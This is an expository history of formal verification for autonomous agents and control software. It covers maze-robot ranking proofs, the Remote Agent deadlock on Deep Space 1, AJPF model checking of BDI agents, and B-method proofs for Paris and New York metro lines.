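The robot goes east whenever it can. If a wall blocks the way, it follows the wall north. If it then meets something to the north, it sets FF and follows the wall south. It needs FF as memory because the north sensor turns off as soon as the robot steps south. Without FF, it would turn north again and move back and forth in the corner forever.

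The body has equations as well. If the robot is at (X, Y), then

next X = X + ME, next Y = Y + MN − MS

where a motor counts as 1 when it is on. The specification is □◇ME, which means that however long the robot has been running, it will move east again at some point.

To prove this, Zhang and Mackworth divide all moments into those when the robot is moving east and those when it isn't, then show that the robot never goes forever without moving east. They use a ranking function, which gives each situation a rank that falls with every further moment the robot spends against the wall and cannot fall forever.

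The rank is a pair of numbers. Let D_N and D_S be the heights of the north and south ends of the current obstacle. Then the rank is

- (1, L + 1) if the way east is clear
- (1, D_N − Y) if the robot is against a wall and FF = 0
- (0, Y − D_S) if the robot is against a wall and FF = 1

Pairs are in dictionary order, so any pair that begins with 0 is lower than any pair that begins with 1. While the robot goes north, its distance to the north end shrinks. When it turns round, the first number drops from 1 to 0, so the pair gets lower even if the second number rises. While it goes south, its distance to the south end shrinks.

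Suppose L = 4 and the robot comes in under the crossbar of an upright T. The stem runs from height 0 to height 4, where the crossbar sticks out over the robot's path. The robot first touches the stem at height 2:

| Tick | Height | East sensor | North sensor | FF | Motor | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | on | off | 0 | north | (1, 2) |
| 1 | 3 | on | on | 0 | none | (1, 1) |
| 2 | 3 | on | on | 1 | south | (0, 3) |
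| 3 | 2 | on | off | 1 | south | (0, 2) |
| 4 | 1 | on | off | 1 | south | (0, 1) |
| 5 | 0 | on | off | 1 | south | (0, 0) |
| 6 | −1 | off | off | 1 | east | (1, 5) |

The rank falls at every tick while the robot is against the wall, even at tick 1, when the robot stands still to set its memory. The rank rises at tick 6, which is allowed because the robot is moving east again.

The ranks also limit the robot to ten ticks in a row against a wall, because only ten pairs lie below (1, 5), from (1, 4) down to (0, 0). Zhang and Mackworth also write a version of the specification with a deadline, which says that whenever the robot isn't moving east, it will move east within 2L ticks, or eight in this case. A robot that first touches the stem at height 0 needs exactly eight ticks.

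Zhang and Mackworth call their method "model checking", but in today's terms it is a proof by invariants and ranking. It doesn't search through all reachable states, because the maze has no edge and so there are infinitely many positions. A person has to come up with the ranking function. They took the proof rules from Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli, who had developed them for concurrent programs.

### A pocket that the proof does not cover

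The following pocket is not in Zhang and Mackworth's paper. It has the same wall from height 0 to height 4 and the same crossbar at the top, plus a second bar at height 0 that also sticks out to the west. The robot enters from the west at height 2, with walls to the east, north and south. Ticks 0 to 4 are the same as in the table. At tick 4 the robot is at height 1 and switches on its south motor, but the lower bar blocks it. The east sensor stays on, so FF never resets and the south motor runs forever. ME never turns on again, so □◇ME is false.

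The proof breaks down at tick 5, where the rank should fall from (0, 1) to (0, 0) but stays at (0, 1) because the robot hasn't moved. The equation for the body, next Y = Y + MN − MS, has no term for walls, so under it the robot would pass through the floor. No other controller using only these three motors could do better, since the only way out is to the west.

Two Ts can also trap the robot if they stand close enough together. The theorem doesn't cover the pocket, which isn't a T, but it does cover these Ts, because the paper requires only that the obstacles be "separated". For example, the stem of one T might end just above the robot's path, while two cells further east stands an upside-down T, with one arm of its base reaching back just below the path. As the robot passes under the first obstacle, its north sensor comes on and sets FF. At the next tick it meets the second obstacle with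 FF still set, so it tries to go south, but the base blocks it and it stays there forever. The obstacles don't touch, and going north would have taken the robot round. The theorem therefore needs a minimum distance between obstacles, which the informal description of the maze doesn't give.

The specification also has a gap, because ME is the command to the motor, not a change in the robot's position. If the wheels spin on a wet floor with nothing in front of the robot, □◇ME holds at every moment even though the robot does not move.

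### Agents that run their own specifications

Concurrent METATEM closes the gap between a specification and a program by running the specification. It grew out of METATEM, a language in which a program is a set of temporal logic rules, each roughly of the form "if this was true in the past, that must be true now or later". Fisher (2006), in *METATEM*, describes how the interpreter works. At each tick, it finds the rules whose conditions hold and chooses what to make true so that their consequences hold too. If a consequence has the form ◇p, meaning that p must be true now or later, the interpreter adds p to a list of outstanding goals and tries the oldest first. If it reaches a contradiction, it goes back and makes a different choice. Fisher cites a theorem that, for rules without variables, this procedure succeeds exactly when the rules are satisfiable.

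In the concurrent version, each agent has its own rules and broadcasts some of the statements it makes true as messages to the others. Michael Fisher and Michael Wooldridge used it in 1993, and again in a journal article in 1997, to prove properties of several agents together. In their example, a controller shares a resource between two clients. Such a system needs only six rules, where "last" means "at the previous tick" and "start" is true only at the beginning:

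| Agent | Rule |
|---|---|
| Controller | last ask₁ ⟹ ◇give₁ |
| Controller | last ask₂ ⟹ ◇give₂ |
| Controller | start ⟹ □¬(give₁ ∧ give₂) |
| Client 1 | start ⟹ ask₁ |
| Client 1 | last ask₁ ⟹ ask₁ |
| Client 2 | last (ask₁ ∧ ¬ask₂) ⟹ ask₂ |

Client 1 is greedy and asks at every tick. Client 2 is more polite and has to ask only if it heard client 1 ask at the previous tick and did not ask then itself. The theorem is that the controller serves both of them infinitely often:

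□◇give₁ ∧ □◇give₂

Client 1 asks at every tick, and the controller's first rule guarantees the resource after each request, so give₁ occurs infinitely often. If client 2 doesn't ask at one tick, its rule makes it ask at the next, because client 1 is always asking. Client 2 therefore asks infinitely often, and the controller's second rule guarantees that give₂ occurs infinitely often too. The argument still holds if messages take one tick to arrive.

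The controller's third rule forbids it from giving to both at once, but it can still keep its promises by alternating. The proof shows what must happen in any run that obeys the rules, and the interpreter must produce such a run. The result therefore depends on trusting the interpreter rather than the program, though the same interpreter runs every program.

Fisher and Wooldridge reasoned about such systems in a temporal belief logic, which adds an operator for "agent i believes that" to □ and ◇. It keeps each agent's information separate. Client 2 can believe ask₂ as soon as it sends the message, while the controller believes it only once the message arrives. Fisher's later account achieves the same separation by tagging every statement with the name of its agent. The meaning of two agents running together is then a single formula:

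(rules of agent 1) ∧ (rules of agent 2) ∧ (rules of communication)

Fisher and Wooldridge state several limits. All agents run in step on one common clock. Their proof system is incomplete, so some true statements about a system can't be proved in it, and they omit most of the proofs. Fisher's retrospective explains why these limits are hard to remove. Agents with separate clocks need a logic that models time with real numbers instead of whole ticks. If rules may contain variables, as in "every train that asks", no complete proof system can exist for the full logic. An interpreter working alone can undo a bad choice, but an agent can't take back a message it has sent, such as one telling a client that the resource is free.

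Most of the applications Fisher lists are simulations. In a railway signalling model from 1993, a station must eventually admit every train that requests entry, and must never admit two trains at once. These are the resource controller's rules, with trains as clients. Another program modelled nurses and alarms in a hospital.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The best-known logics of the period took a different approach and described agents in terms of mental states. According to *Agent-Oriented Software Engineering*, a survey of the field, the two leading versions were those of Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque and of Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff. Cohen and Levesque start with beliefs and goals and define an intention in terms of them. Rao and Georgeff treat intentions as basic too, and their version became known as the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. The survey gives an example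 from process control, in which one agent has to keep another informed about a valve:

Believes(i, valve 32 is open) ⟹ Intends(i, Believes(j, valve 32 is open))

This states what agent i should bring about but not how, as a specification should. BDI ideas also led to working software such as the Procedural Reasoning System, which came out of the Stanford Research Institute and has explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Developers used it for an air-traffic control system that went into field trials at Sydney airport.

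But the logic was hard to apply to actual software. It describes an agent's beliefs as the set of possible worlds that the agent can't rule out. Rosenschein and Kaelbling also used possible worlds, but they tied them to the states of an actual machine, so anyone could work out what knowledge a given bit carried. BDI logics usually had no such link, so an engineer who wanted to prove the valve rule for a real program had no exact way to tell which of its data structures counted as an intention. The logic also assumed that agents were perfect reasoners with unlimited resources. The survey found comparatively few serious attempts to specify real systems in this way.

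Researchers knew about the problem. In *Formalisms for Multi-Agent Systems*, d'Inverno, Fisher and colleagues report on a 1996 workshop panel that included Fisher and Wooldridge. They complain that in many theories the link to an implementation is "informal and intuitive". One of the panel's discussion points was that at least 90% of the next 700 formalisms for agents would have no impact. Better proof methods followed. *Clausal resolution in a logic of rational agency* presents one for a logic of time and belief that is sound, complete and always terminates, but its examples are again simple.

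### What kept the examples small

Each of these proofs needed somebody to write a description of the relevant part of the world that was both true and short enough to reason about. This is possible for T-shaped walls on a grid, but hardly for a kitchen. In their 2003 overview, *A Formal Approach to Agent Design*, Mackworth and Zhang report applying their approach to lifts, a car-like robot and robot football. One of their robots, Spinoza, had to find a ball with its camera, chase it and kick it. They write that its control system will meet its specification if the designer has adequately modelled the dynamics of the robot and the ball. The same condition applied in the maze, but a rolling ball seen through a camera is much harder to model than a wall detected by a bumper.

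The proofs also took ingenuity. The maze controller's proof measures progress with a pair of numbers in dictionary order, a choice that isn't obvious from the controller's equations. Mackworth and Zhang say that their method is automatic only if the set of possible values is finite and time is discrete. Automated proof can also be slow. Even for propositional temporal logic, deciding whether a formula can be true is PSPACE-complete, and the standard procedures can take exponential time. Industrial-scale proofs, such as those for driverless trains, depended on tools that generated the proof obligations and discharged many of them.

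As with the bumper robot's table and network, the whole theorem, including the ranking function, would also hold for a trained network that matched the maze controller in all eight combinations of its two sensors and FF. The advantage of the written controller was that a person could tell what to measure from its plan, which was to go north until blocked and then south. Kaelbling herself was already working on learning by 1990. She developed algorithms for learning by trial and error and demonstrated them on a small mobile robot. She wanted to move the burden of producing correct programs from the programmer to the agent.

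Later researchers made verification more manageable by excluding the world from what they verified. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) applies model checking only to the part of a system that makes decisions, and relies on separate analysis for what the body and its surroundings will do. It verifies that the agent always tries to achieve its goals as far as its beliefs and abilities allow, so its guarantees cover the agent's decisions but not their effects. By that standard, a robot stuck in the pocket could still be correct if it believed the wall ended further south and kept trying to get there.

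## Exhaustive checking of agent programs

Each hand proof from the 1980s and 1990s required someone to find the right invariant or ranking function. Model checking avoids this step if the model has few enough states to search. In 1997 NASA researchers tried model checking on software that later controlled a spacecraft. Other researchers then built a model checker for agents programmed in terms of beliefs and goals.

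### Remote Agent

Spacecraft operators usually send up a long list of timed commands that they have worked out on the ground. Remote Agent, which two NASA centres built for the probe Deep Space 1, received goals instead, such as photographing certain asteroids, and worked out the commands on board. It had three main parts:

- The planner turned goals into a flexible plan, using a model of the spacecraft's resources.
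- The executive broke the plan down into commands and ran many tasks at the same time. If it could not carry out a plan, it asked for a new one.
- The diagnosis system, Livingstone, compared sensor readings with a model of how each component behaves when it works and when it fails. It then suggested repairs.

In one test scenario, the camera's switch appeared to be stuck on. The executive's attempt to turn the camera off failed, and the planner produced a new plan that left it on.

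People wrote all of Remote Agent's models and code, but they couldn't list in advance everything it might do. Pecheur's *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* explains that testing is difficult because an autonomous controller has to respond to any combination of events, and its threads can run in many different orders. A test suite can try only a few of these cases.

### The check before the flight

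*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues used SPIN, a model checker from Bell Labs, in April and May 1997 to check the part of the executive that stops tasks from interfering with each other. A task may need a property to stay true while it runs, for example that the camera is on. It first locks this property in a table so that no other task can switch the camera off. A database records what is actually true on board. A background program, the daemon, compares the table with the database and, if a locked property no longer holds, interrupts the tasks that depend on it.

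SPIN cannot read LISP, the language of the executive, so the team rewrote about 3,000 lines of LISP as a 500-line model. They kept the operations on the lock table and left out most other details. They also limited the number of tasks and properties to keep the search small. This took about 12 person-weeks, and the checking itself took about one week. There were two requirements:

- A task releases all its locks before it ends.
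- If a locked property breaks, all tasks that depend on it eventually stop, either by themselves or because the daemon interrupts them.

The team wrote the second requirement as □(property broken ⟹ ◇tasks informed).

SPIN typically explored 3,000 to 200,000 states in half a second to 20 seconds, depending on the version of the model. The work revealed five errors. One violated the first requirement, three violated the second, and one merely caused some code to run twice. In the locking error, the daemon could interrupt a task just before the task released a lock, and the task would end with the lock still in place. The programmers had protected everything except the release itself against such an interruption.

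All five errors were also in the LISP program, and the programmers said they would probably not have found them otherwise. But the team had used their judgement to simplify the program into a model, without proving that the model kept all the program's errors. So even if SPIN had found no errors, the LISP program could still have had some.

### A lost wakeup

One of the five errors became important later. The daemon sleeps when it has nothing to do. Any change to the database or the lock table counts as an event, which adds one to a counter and wakes any task that is waiting for it. The daemon keeps its own copy of the count and goes through a loop:

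1. Compare the lock table with the database and deal with any mismatch.
2. If the counter differs from the copy, update the copy and go back to step 1.
3. Otherwise, sleep until the next event.

The purpose of the counter is to catch events that occur while the daemon is busy. SPIN found a run in which it fails to do so. With invented numbers for the counter, the run goes like this:

| Daemon | Rest of the system | Counter | Daemon's copy |
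|---|---|---|---|
| Compares table and database, finds no mismatch | | 7 | 7 |
| Compares counter and copy, finds no new event | | 7 | 7 |
| Is about to sleep | A property breaks, and the event wakes nobody because nobody is asleep yet | 8 | 7 |
| Goes to sleep anyway | | 8 | 7 |

The daemon now sleeps through the event it should respond to. If no other event follows, it never informs the tasks, which violates the second requirement. Havelund and colleagues suggested putting the test and the sleep into a critical section, a stretch of code that the scheduler cannot interrupt.

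### Deadlock on Deep Space 1

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. At about seven the next morning, some 20 hours later, engineers noticed that it had not switched off the ion engine when it should have. The executive was stuck, but the spacecraft and the rest of the software were healthy. By late afternoon the engineers had found the cause, a missing critical section.

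Two of the executive's tasks were taking turns, each waiting for an event that the other produced. One of them ran this loop:

1. If the counter for event A has not changed, sleep until event A.
2. Update the copy of the counter.
3. Signal event B.

In flight, event A arrived after the test in step 1 but before the task fell asleep. The task missed it and so never signalled event B. The other task was waiting for event B, so it never signalled event A again. The daemon might have woken up at the next change on board, but each of these two tasks could be woken only by the other.

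SPIN had found the same error two years earlier in another part of the executive. It had not shown up in more than 300 hours of system testing. According to Nayak, Bernard and colleagues in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, the two threads had also raced each other thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock. The engineers wrote a patch, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock seemed very unlikely to recur. On the Friday, Remote Agent ran a new six-hour scenario with the error still in its code and met its remaining objectives.

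That weekend, the NASA group that had done the 1997 check tried to find the error without knowing where it was. One team read the source code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The other wrote a small model of these in Java and checked it with Java PathFinder, a program the group had built to translate Java into SPIN's language. By Sunday morning they had found the deadlock. But members of both teams had noticed that the code resembled the 1997 error, and they knew that the failure involved communication between two processes. The experiment therefore shows that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion, but not that it could have found the error in the whole executive unaided.

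A test runs threads only in the order the scheduler produces, whereas a model checker tries every order the model allows. This is why SPIN could find an error of this kind in seconds when hundreds of hours of testing did not. But testing was still indispensable. Nayak and colleagues report that tests on their simplest equipment revealed over 800 bugs in six months. Engineers also discovered in early 1999 that the planner sometimes failed to find a plan in time. One reason was that they had assumed in their tests that the spacecraft would never take more than 20 minutes to turn, when some turns took over an hour. The SPIN model did not cover the planner or the length of a turn.

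The 1997 check could not have caught the deadlock, because programmers wrote the faulty code after the check had ended. Havelund and colleagues add that they had set out to evaluate the technique, not to approve Remote Agent, and lacked the resources to check all of it. A model-checking result applies only to the part and version of a program that was checked. But the mistake found in 1997 can occur wherever a task tests a counter and then goes to sleep. The people who read the code that weekend spotted the pattern by eye, so reviewing the new code for this one mistake might have been enough to catch the deadlock.

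### Running the agent inside the checker

Pecheur writes that the most time-consuming part of checking software at the time was turning programs into models. A second version of Java PathFinder removed this step for Java. It is a modified Java virtual machine, the software that runs Java programs. Whenever a program can continue in more than one way, the machine saves the state, follows one option, and later returns to that state to try the others. Java PathFinder is still in use. *Petrify* (2026) introduces a newer tool for detecting deadlocks and compares it with Java PathFinder, which it describes as mature.

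AJPF, or Agent Java PathFinder, extends this approach to BDI agents, which choose what to do based on their beliefs, goals and intentions. Many of these agents are written in Gwendolen, a language that researchers at the universities of Liverpool and Durham designed for verification. A Gwendolen program consists mainly of plans, each with a trigger (such as a new belief or goal), a condition that must hold, and a list of things to do. The Gwendolen interpreter is a Java program, so AJPF can run it with the agent's real plans. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) point out in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* that AJPF therefore checks the code the agent will use in operation, not a separate model of it.

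Requirements for AJPF combine □ and ◇ with operators for the agent's state of mind, including B for "the agent believes" and A for "the agent's last action was". These operators have exact meanings in terms of the program. B *obstacle* is true if the agent's stored beliefs contain or imply *obstacle*. An agent intends something if that is one of its current goals and it has selected a plan for it. The BDI logics of the 1990s usually lacked such a link to a program's data.

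AJPF can check an agent without a model of the world. The researcher lists every belief the sensors could give the agent, and a small Java program supplies a random combination of them each time the agent acts. AJPF explores both outcomes of every random choice, so it checks the agent against every combination of beliefs in every order.

In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis gives a minimal example of a robot with two plans: stop if there is an obstacle, and follow the path if there is a path. Each of the two beliefs can be true or false, so there are four cases to check. If the programmer mistakenly gives the path plan priority, the robot behaves correctly in three cases but drives on when it sees both a path and an obstacle. According to Dennis, most errors found by exhaustive checking are wrong or missing priorities when several things happen at once.

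### An aircraft and the Rules of the Air

Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, applied these tools to an agent that takes the place of a pilot. They chose three of the British Rules of the Air:

- When two aircraft approach each other head-on, each turns right.
- Near an aerodrome, an aircraft makes all its turns to the left unless told otherwise.
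- An aircraft does not taxi without permission.

They wanted rules that might conflict, and a pilot who meets another aircraft head-on near an aerodrome can't obey both of the first two. For the agent, the head-on rule became

□(B *object approaching* ⟹ B *direction right*).

Webster and colleagues began with simple models of the aircraft's control system in SPIN and in PRISM, a model checker that handles probabilities. Checking a rule took milliseconds. They then wrote a Gwendolen agent with 36 plans, which could taxi, take off, navigate, avoid other aircraft and land. Checking this agent with AJPF took minutes or hours. The agent satisfied all three rules.

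To test whether AJPF would detect a realistic mistake, the agent was changed so that it no longer put avoiding a collision ahead of navigating. The aircraft started to turn right, away from the other aircraft, but then turned left again to follow its route. AJPF reported that this violated the head-on rule.

Webster and colleagues also wrote a cleverer agent that considers what the other pilot seems to intend. If an approaching aircraft dips its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and turning right would make a collision more likely, so the agent also turns left. This breaks the head-on rule as written. They replaced the rule with three, for when the other pilot intends to turn right, intends to turn left, or has unknown intentions, and the agent satisfied all of them. They argue that a good human pilot would do the same. That may be true, but AJPF did not establish it. People judged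 the exception sensible and rewrote the specification to allow it.

Somebody also has to read the formulas, as a small error in their report shows. The printed taxi rule for the Gwendolen agent contains an extra ¬, so it forbids the aircraft to taxi if the agent believes it has permission. This is probably just a misprint, since Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in an article also called *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, print the rule correctly. But a model checker would have checked the agent against the rule as written.

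### Satellites and broken thrusters

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* reports states and times for another agent, which keeps a satellite in its place in a formation. Its developers had not written it with verification in mind, and they had already tested it in simulation and on physical models. The agent requests a plan for reaching its position, carries it out, and switches to a spare fuel line if a thruster breaks. Checks on a laptop gave these results:

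| Thrusters that can break | Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | If planning works and plans succeed, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| One | The same, if the thruster can always be repaired | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| Any of three | If planning works, the agent eventually believes that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

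The researchers wanted to prove the stronger property in the second row for all three thrusters, but the automaton was too large to build in a reasonable time.

The checks revealed errors that the earlier tests had missed. For instance, the agent had no plan for a thruster that broke again after a repair, or for learning of a breakage after it had given up on a manoeuvre. The developers added plans for these cases. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe another bug, in which a satellite that received new orders while recovering from a fault could try to move to two places at once.

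The longest of these checks covered about 3.5 states per second. SPIN covered about 10,000 per second in its largest check of Remote Agent, on a 1990s computer. Java PathFinder is slow because it executes real code to produce each new state. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) still describes AJPF as "particularly slow" and mentions translations that let SPIN or PRISM do the checking instead.

### How beliefs multiply

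Speed matters because of state explosion. An agent with n yes/no beliefs can face 2ⁿ combinations of them:

| Beliefs | Combinations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 |

The beliefs can also change after every action. Over k actions, n beliefs have (2ⁿ)ᵏ = 2ⁿᵏ possible histories, which is more than a million for four beliefs and five actions. Many histories lead to the same state, and the checker explores each state only once, so it doesn't have to follow every history to the end. Each additional belief can still double the work.

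Exhaustive checking must cover every possible input, so the agents in these studies receive a few simple facts, such as "too close", instead of the distance in centimetres. A neural network that reads camera images can't be checked this way because there are far too many possible images.

Researchers can shrink the search by assuming that some combinations of beliefs never occur. Dennis describes a cruise control agent with four beliefs: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. The agent had to satisfy the requirement that, once the car has believed it is safe, it will always eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. With all 16 combinations of beliefs allowed, the check covered 4,906 states and took 32 minutes 17 seconds. The researchers then assumed that the driver never presses both pedals and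 accelerates only when it is safe. This left ten combinations, and the check covered 1,677 states and took 8 minutes 22 seconds.

The faster proof does not cover reckless drivers. The original program could overrule a driver who accelerated when it was unsafe. When the researchers removed this override, the agent failed the full check but still passed the faster check, which relied on the assumptions. In a motorway simulation with a driver who accelerated at will, only a runtime monitor that checked for violations of the assumptions gave a warning.

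### Right choices from wrong beliefs

A common objection to these proofs is that they start from the agent's beliefs and don't check whether its perception is accurate. If the aircraft's sensor misses an approaching plane, the agent flies straight on and still satisfies the head-on rule, because it never believed anything was approaching. The Airbus software at Warsaw would likewise have passed a check that it never opens the reversers unless it believes the aircraft is on the ground.

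Webster and colleagues used PRISM to estimate the effect of a poor sensor. When the sensor detected 95% of approaching aircraft, the head-on rule held throughout only 87% of the model's runs. The gap probably arises because one run can include several encounters. The chance of detecting every aircraft is 0.95², or about 90%, when there are two and about 86% when there are three.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept that their proofs do not cover perception. They argue that whether an agent chooses correctly given its beliefs is a separate question from how accurate those beliefs are, and they give several reasons for this separation. Nobody can model the real world completely, so a proof about real outcomes will always depend on assumptions. We also judge people this way, and consider someone to have behaved safely if they competently make the safest choice they can, given what they know. When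 regulators certify an ordinary aircraft, they assume that the pilot will try to keep it safe, whereas an agent's choices can be checked. Finally, the separation distinguishes an agent that causes harm because it was misinformed from one that chose an option it believed to be dangerous.

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* shows how the two parts fit together, with a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a survivor after an earthquake. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot will actually find the survivor, the researchers had to add three assumptions:

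- The robot believes it sees a person exactly when it is in the same square as the person.
- The robot is always in the square where it believes it is.
- The person does not move.

The conclusion then follows, since the robot must eventually enter the survivor's square, where its sensor will detect them. Without the third assumption, the proof fails because the survivor could keep moving to squares the robot has already searched.

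The same paper connects a decision-maker to a proof about physics. Other researchers had already proved that a car will not hit the one in front if it follows certain rules, including that it may accelerate only at a safe distance. AJPF proved that a cruise control agent obeys this rule as far as it can tell:

□(A *accelerate* ⟹ B *safe*).

Together, the two proofs rule out a collision if the car also follows the other rules and *safe* is true whenever the agent believes it.

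This reply is logically sound and turns hidden assumptions into statements that someone can test, but it doesn't make them easier to establish. A bumper switch is simple enough to test thoroughly, but if a neural network produces the agent's beliefs from camera images, their accuracy may be the hardest thing to show and the most likely cause of an accident. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell recommend this combination for hazardous places such as nuclear sites, with a BDI agent making the main decisions and learned models used only for narrower functions such as vision.

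### A one-plan agent for nuclear inspection

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) used AJPF to check an agent whose only job is to stop a robot. The robot patrols a nuclear waste store using ordinary, unverified navigation software. The agent receives a warning when the laser scanner detects an obstacle within five centimetres. The agent is a Gwendolen program with a single plan. When it comes to believe *too close*, it sends the stop command and adds the belief *stopped*.

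The written requirement was that the robot must stop immediately. AJPF can't express time limits, so the formula became

□(B *too close* ⟹ ◇B *stopped*),

which allows any delay. The formula is also about beliefs only. Because the plan adds *stopped* straight after sending the command, the formula would still be true if the brakes had failed. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge the problem with timing and suggest a different tool for it.

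The printed excerpt of the verification environment supplies the belief *stopped* at random, but not *too close*. Unless another part of the code supplies *too close*, the agent never believes it during the check, and the formula is true without the plan ever running.

Benjumea and colleagues also used Dafny, a separate program verifier, to prove that the component that passes on speed commands replaces them with zero once it receives a stop request. The proof covers a model of the component, since the real one is written in Python. They tested the whole robot in a laboratory with cones and barrels, some of which they moved while it drove. It stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit. They caution that stopping is not always safe, for example if the robot comes to rest beside a hazard.

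## Machine-checked proof in driverless trains

The software that keeps metro trains apart handles positions, speeds and tables describing a whole line, so it has far too many states to search them all. Such a search was already slow for agents with a few yes/no beliefs. Since the 1990s, engineers in Paris have instead used the B method to prove such software correct as they write it. A tool generates the proof obligations, proves most of them automatically and checks the proofs that people supply for the rest.

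In the late 1980s the Paris transport operator, RATP, was introducing SACEM, a computer system that controls train speeds on a suburban line. Bonvoisin (2016), in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, recounts that track trials revealed unsafe behaviour after the software had completed its validation. Experts, including Jean-Raymond Abrial, the inventor of the B method, then used proof, without any tools, to fix bugs that the tests had missed. In 1993 RATP paid to turn the tools for B into a product, Atelier B, and in 1995 it required its supplier, now part of Siemens, to use B for the driverless Line 14.

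### An abstract machine and its refinement

A development in B starts with an abstract machine, which consists of variables, an invariant and operations that change the variables. For example, take a circular line divided into several sections, on which all trains run in the same direction. The variable *at* gives the section each train is in, and the constant *next* gives the section that follows each section. The invariant is that two trains never share a section. The only operation, step(t), either leaves train t where it is or, if the next section is empty, moves it there. The abstract machine doesn't determine which, because a specification in B can leave choices open until the program is written.

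A refinement is a more detailed version, closer to code. To find out whether a section is empty, the abstract machine has to consider every train. A program can do this faster by looking up one entry in an array, so the refinement adds an array called *occ*:

| | Abstract machine | Refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | at | at, occ |
| Invariant | at(t) ≠ at(u) for any two different trains t and u | occ(s) = 1 if there is a train in section s, otherwise occ(s) = 0 |
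| step(t) | Do nothing or, if no train is in next(at(t)), set at(t) to next(at(t)) | If occ(next(at(t))) = 0, set occ(at(t)) to 0, then occ(next(at(t))) to 1, then at(t) to next(at(t)); otherwise do nothing |

The abstract machine and the refinement each create proof obligations. In simplified form, they are:

1. No two trains share a section at the start.
2. If no two trains share a section before step(t), no two share one afterwards.
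3. The array matches the trains' positions at the start.
4. Whenever the refinement moves a train, the abstract machine allows that move.
5. If the array matches the trains' positions before step(t), it matches them afterwards.

Obligations 1 and 3 concern only the starting values. Obligation 2 holds because t is the only train that moves, and it moves into an empty section. Obligation 4 holds because an entry of 0 means the section is empty. Obligation 5 requires checking only the two entries that change. The new section's entry becomes 1, which is right because t is now there. The old section's entry becomes 0, which is right only if no other train was in that section, and the abstract machine's invariant guarantees that none was.

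If the programmer forgets to set the old section's entry to 0, obligation 5 can't be proved, because the array shows an empty section as occupied. This bug wouldn't cause a collision, but every section would soon look occupied and all the trains would stop. The programmer learns of the bug from the failed proof, before the program runs.

Engineers keep refining the model until it contains only deterministic instructions that a code generator can translate into a programming language such as Ada. *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project* (2021), a set of slides about the airport shuttle at Roissy, describes a refinement in which the shuttle's developers turned a set of occupied blocks of track into an array of true/false values.

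The example also contains the false assumption that a train jumps from one section to the next. A real train has a length and is in two sections at once while it crosses the boundary. All five obligations hold even though the assumption is false.

### Paris, Roissy and New York

ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues (2026), in *A History of Formal Methods in Railways*, give figures for Line 14 and for the Roissy shuttle. For New York's Canarsie Line, the figures below are totals from charts by a Siemens engineer, Dollé (2007), in *B in Large-Scale Projects*.

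| Line | In service | Lines of B | Proof obligations | Proved by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Métro Line 14 | October 1998 | over 115,000 | 27,800 | 8.1% |
| Roissy airport shuttle | April 2007 | 183,000 | 43,610 | 3.3% |
| Canarsie Line, New York | 2006 | 273,000 | 82,500 | – |

On Line 14, the proved software locates the trains, works out how far each may go, supervises their speed and applies the brakes. People had to guide the proofs of about 2,250 obligations. The developers ran no unit tests (tests of individual components) on the safety-critical parts, but they did test the assembled software and the whole system.

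At Roissy, automatic refinement tools produced 64% of the lines of B. The developers also gave the prover 290 extra rules of inference. A false rule could have let the prover prove something untrue, so each rule had to be validated separately, and 47 of them needed some human work. ClearSy's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms* gives higher counts for the same shuttle, partly because it includes comments and covers two computers.

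The Canarsie Line isn't driverless, but Dollé considers its software more complex than Line 14's. Trains with the new equipment share the track with trains that lack it, and the software calculates speeds continuously, whereas Line 14 used precomputed tables. Siemens wrote every safety-critical function in B, except for low-level input and output, the configuration files and the main loop. The proof does not cover the sensors, which are also safety-critical.

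Siemens came to see B as cheaper than conventional methods. Essamé and Dollé (2006) write in *B in Large-Scale Projects* that building software with B costs no more, and that the whole process from specification to validation costs less. They attribute the saving to the company's experience, which by then included eight years of work and its own refinement tools, so a newcomer might not see it. Siemens was also selling these systems, and independent figures are scarce. Ter Beek and colleagues know of only one cost-benefit analysis of formal methods in railways. It found benefits five times the cost to the infrastructure managers, but it concerned a demonstration of a communication protocol, not a metro.

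### Reports of no bugs

Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020) report in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* that nobody found a bug in Line 14's proved software once the proof was complete, whether during validation, track tests or more than 20 years of operation. Bonvoisin writes that the software has never needed modification since it went into service.

Both sources have an interest in this result. Lecomte and colleagues work for ClearSy, the French company that develops Atelier B and does B projects for customers. ClearSy also employs one of the six people who wrote the 2026 history. Bonvoisin works for RATP, which paid for the tools and chose the method. RATP's statement is somewhat credible because it runs the trains and would have to deal with any failure, but neither organisation published fault records with these statements.

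The claim may well be accurate, but it doesn't show that B was the reason, because nobody built a second Line 14 without B for comparison. Ter Beek and colleagues recall from their own work with industry that railway companies were all building safe products, each by its own method. They also know of no published account of a railway formal-methods project that substantially failed, although they suspect there have been some.

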